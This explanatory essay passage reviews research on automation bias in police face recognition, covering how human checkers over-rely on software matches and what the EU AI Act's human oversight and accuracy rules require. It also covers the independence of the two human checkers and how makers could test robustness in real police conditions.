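Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used more realistic advice. They told 129 people, truthfully, that a simulated system would be right on 92.3 percent of pairs. People's accuracy rose from 65.3 percent before the advice to 78.9 percent after it, but they would have done better still by copying every answer the system gave. The published counts show that people changed a wrong answer to a right one 1,513 times after correct advice, and a right answer to a wrong one 138 times after wrong advice. When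 the advice was wrong, people who had been guessing switched to it 33 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for people who had felt certain.

The advice did much more good than harm, mainly because it was usually right. If people kept switching at the same rates, it would stop helping once its accuracy fell below about 52 percent. When the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate on the list is wrong.

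People also rely more on the software when the pictures are harder to judge. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that an algorithm's decisions influenced people more when the faces were masked. Poor police footage may have the same effect, and the software is least reliable on such footage.

Mueller and colleagues gave people the real output of a face recognition system that made no mistakes on the test, and told them it was over 99.9 percent accurate on similar tests. Nobody using it got a perfect score. People shown only its verdict, without the similarity score, also became more inclined to say "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. A human check can therefore make the results of a very accurate system worse, which is a reason not to assume that more human control is always safer.

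### Choosing from a list

Police search a list of candidates, which is harder than comparing one pair of faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed students a passport photograph with eight candidates chosen by real software. The right person was in half of the lists. Students were correct on only 45 percent of lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the software at work did no better than untrained people, so experience alone does not seem to be enough to improve accuracy. A small group of specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

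In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 participants stills from real investigations, each with three candidates who were all presumably innocent. In one task, they randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the culprit, but they were about equally likely to choose any of the three as the culprit.

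Background information affected the choice more. In another task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, and that candidate received 51 percent of the accusations. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks used different faces, and most participants failed an attention check. But the result is relevant to police work because an officer who searches a mugshot database knows that the people in it have been arrested before.

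Overall, 74 percent of participants accused an innocent person in the first task and 57 percent in the second. The participants were online volunteers who may have expected one of the three to be guilty. A detective may expect the same, especially if the software has a good reputation.

### The police case for the tool

Grother's summary of the research gives police good reasons to use face recognition software. The software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, particularly when the people are tired, rushed or untrained. It can also search millions of photographs, whereas a person can remember about 5,000 faces. People may still do better with someone they know well, with twins, or when a small feature such as a scar rules out a match.

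Police also argue that a lead does not have to be perfect. In an article by Innovatrics, which sells face recognition, Inspector Joseph Courtesis says some algorithms are 99.88 percent accurate, but that a match should never be the sole basis for an arrest. His figure is exactly 100 percent minus the 0.12 percent miss rate on mugshots, so it is probably a poor guide to accuracy on security footage. The rest of the argument is sound. If ten leads in a hundred are wrong and detectives check them all, they make ten short inquiries that lead nowhere, and without the search they might have had no lead at all.

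The argument depends on users checking the results, and many have had little preparation for this. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report which found that only 5 percent of FBI agents using face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats remote biometric identification as a high-risk use. This category includes police searches that identify people at a distance without their active involvement, but not border gates that only confirm a traveller's identity.

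Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and overrule it. They must also be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match from remote biometric identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. A wide exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers this rule disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt its police, who are among the users most likely to detain someone because of a wrong match.

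Article 26 also prohibits police searching recorded footage from relying on the software's output alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. This resembles the Kentucky ruling, and it does not specify how much other evidence is enough.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. The maker must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people. The article does not set a minimum score or list the conditions to test.

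None of these duties applies to police face search yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review). The delay is partly meant to give companies technical standards and guidance before they must comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

### Does awareness reduce bias?

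Telling people to resist an algorithm's verdict does not reliably work. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed verdicts on screen beside pairs of faces, and wrong verdicts lowered people's accuracy. Hua and colleagues note that people followed the verdicts even when told to ignore them. The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Reminders to verify did not help Skitka's students, but a lesson on the two kinds of error made them follow wrong instructions less often. Vicente and Matute's warnings also helped.

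Awareness may therefore be useful, but it is too weak to be the main protection. It is also hard to enforce, a problem Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The maker has to enable awareness, but the police force decides how much time and training its officers get and how much pressure they work under. A maker could put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and argue that it had done its part. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the state of research on automation bias. The standards could then require measures that have worked in experiments, and the delay leaves time to add them.

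### Are two checkers independent?

Suppose each officer accepts 25 percent of wrong matches, the figure for volunteers who saw the "same person" label. If their mistakes are independent, both accept

0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25 percent

But some innocent people look so much like the culprit that they fool almost everyone. Suppose officers accept 45 percent of the wrong matches in one half of cases and 5 percent in the other half. The average is still 25 percent, but both officers now accept

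½ × (0.45² + 0.05²) = 10.25 percent

Two checkers are still much better than one, but they let through about 60 percent more mistakes than the simple calculation suggests. The software makes this worse because it is designed to select the faces that most resemble the culprit's. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that people and algorithms tend to find the same pairs of faces difficult.

The officers can also influence each other. The Act requires separate verification, but it does not require the second officer to be unaware of the first one's verdict or the software's score. Its preamble allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a human's verdict influenced people as much as a computer's, so a second officer who knows that a colleague has confirmed the match is not an independent check.

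Stewart and Kukucka recommend that a qualified colleague check the match without knowing the first person's decision. They also suggest hiding the scores, shuffling the candidates and adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died. If an officer picks one of these faces, the mistake is obvious and harms nobody.

Radiologists can read a mammogram before they see the AI's opinion, but no officer can look through 12 million photographs first. The nearest equivalent is for the officer to write down the culprit's visible features, such as the shape of an ear or a scar, before opening the candidate list. The second officer could then receive the still and a shuffled set of faces without being told which one is the suspect. This would remove the influence of the label, but only evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as a phone's location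 or a receipt, can remove the influence of the resemblance.

### How a maker could show robustness

Under Article 15, a maker could state its software's accuracy on mugshots and honestly describe how it was measured, but a police force would learn little from this about the software's accuracy on images from its own cameras. A finite list of tests can't cover every condition, so it is more useful to test the software in the conditions where the force will use it and block its use in others.

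The maker could film volunteers with the force's cameras, at different distances and times of day, and put photos of only half of them in the database. Searches for that half would measure the miss rate, and searches for the others would measure the false positive rate. If 1,000 independent searches for absent people returned nobody, the maker could say with 95 percent confidence that the false positive rate under those conditions was below 0.3 percent. The maker would have to report results separately by image quality and demographic group, since a good average could hide a rate of 1 in 16 in some of these categories.

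Generated faces could extend the test to more people and more kinds of image damage, and *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) uses them for this purpose. With generated faces, a tester can change blur or resolution while keeping everything else the same. Testers would still need real footage to confirm that the software treats generated and real faces alike.

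The software could also refuse pictures outside the tested range. A minimum resolution, for example, would exclude the tiny faces that get high match scores against strangers. Even when police have only a poor picture, a search that mostly returns strangers is a weak lead and could send them after the wrong person.

White and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that tests of software alone leave out the officers. The software's maker and a police force could mix the wrong candidates from these trials with right ones, send them to the force's usual two checkers, and count how many wrong candidates both confirm.
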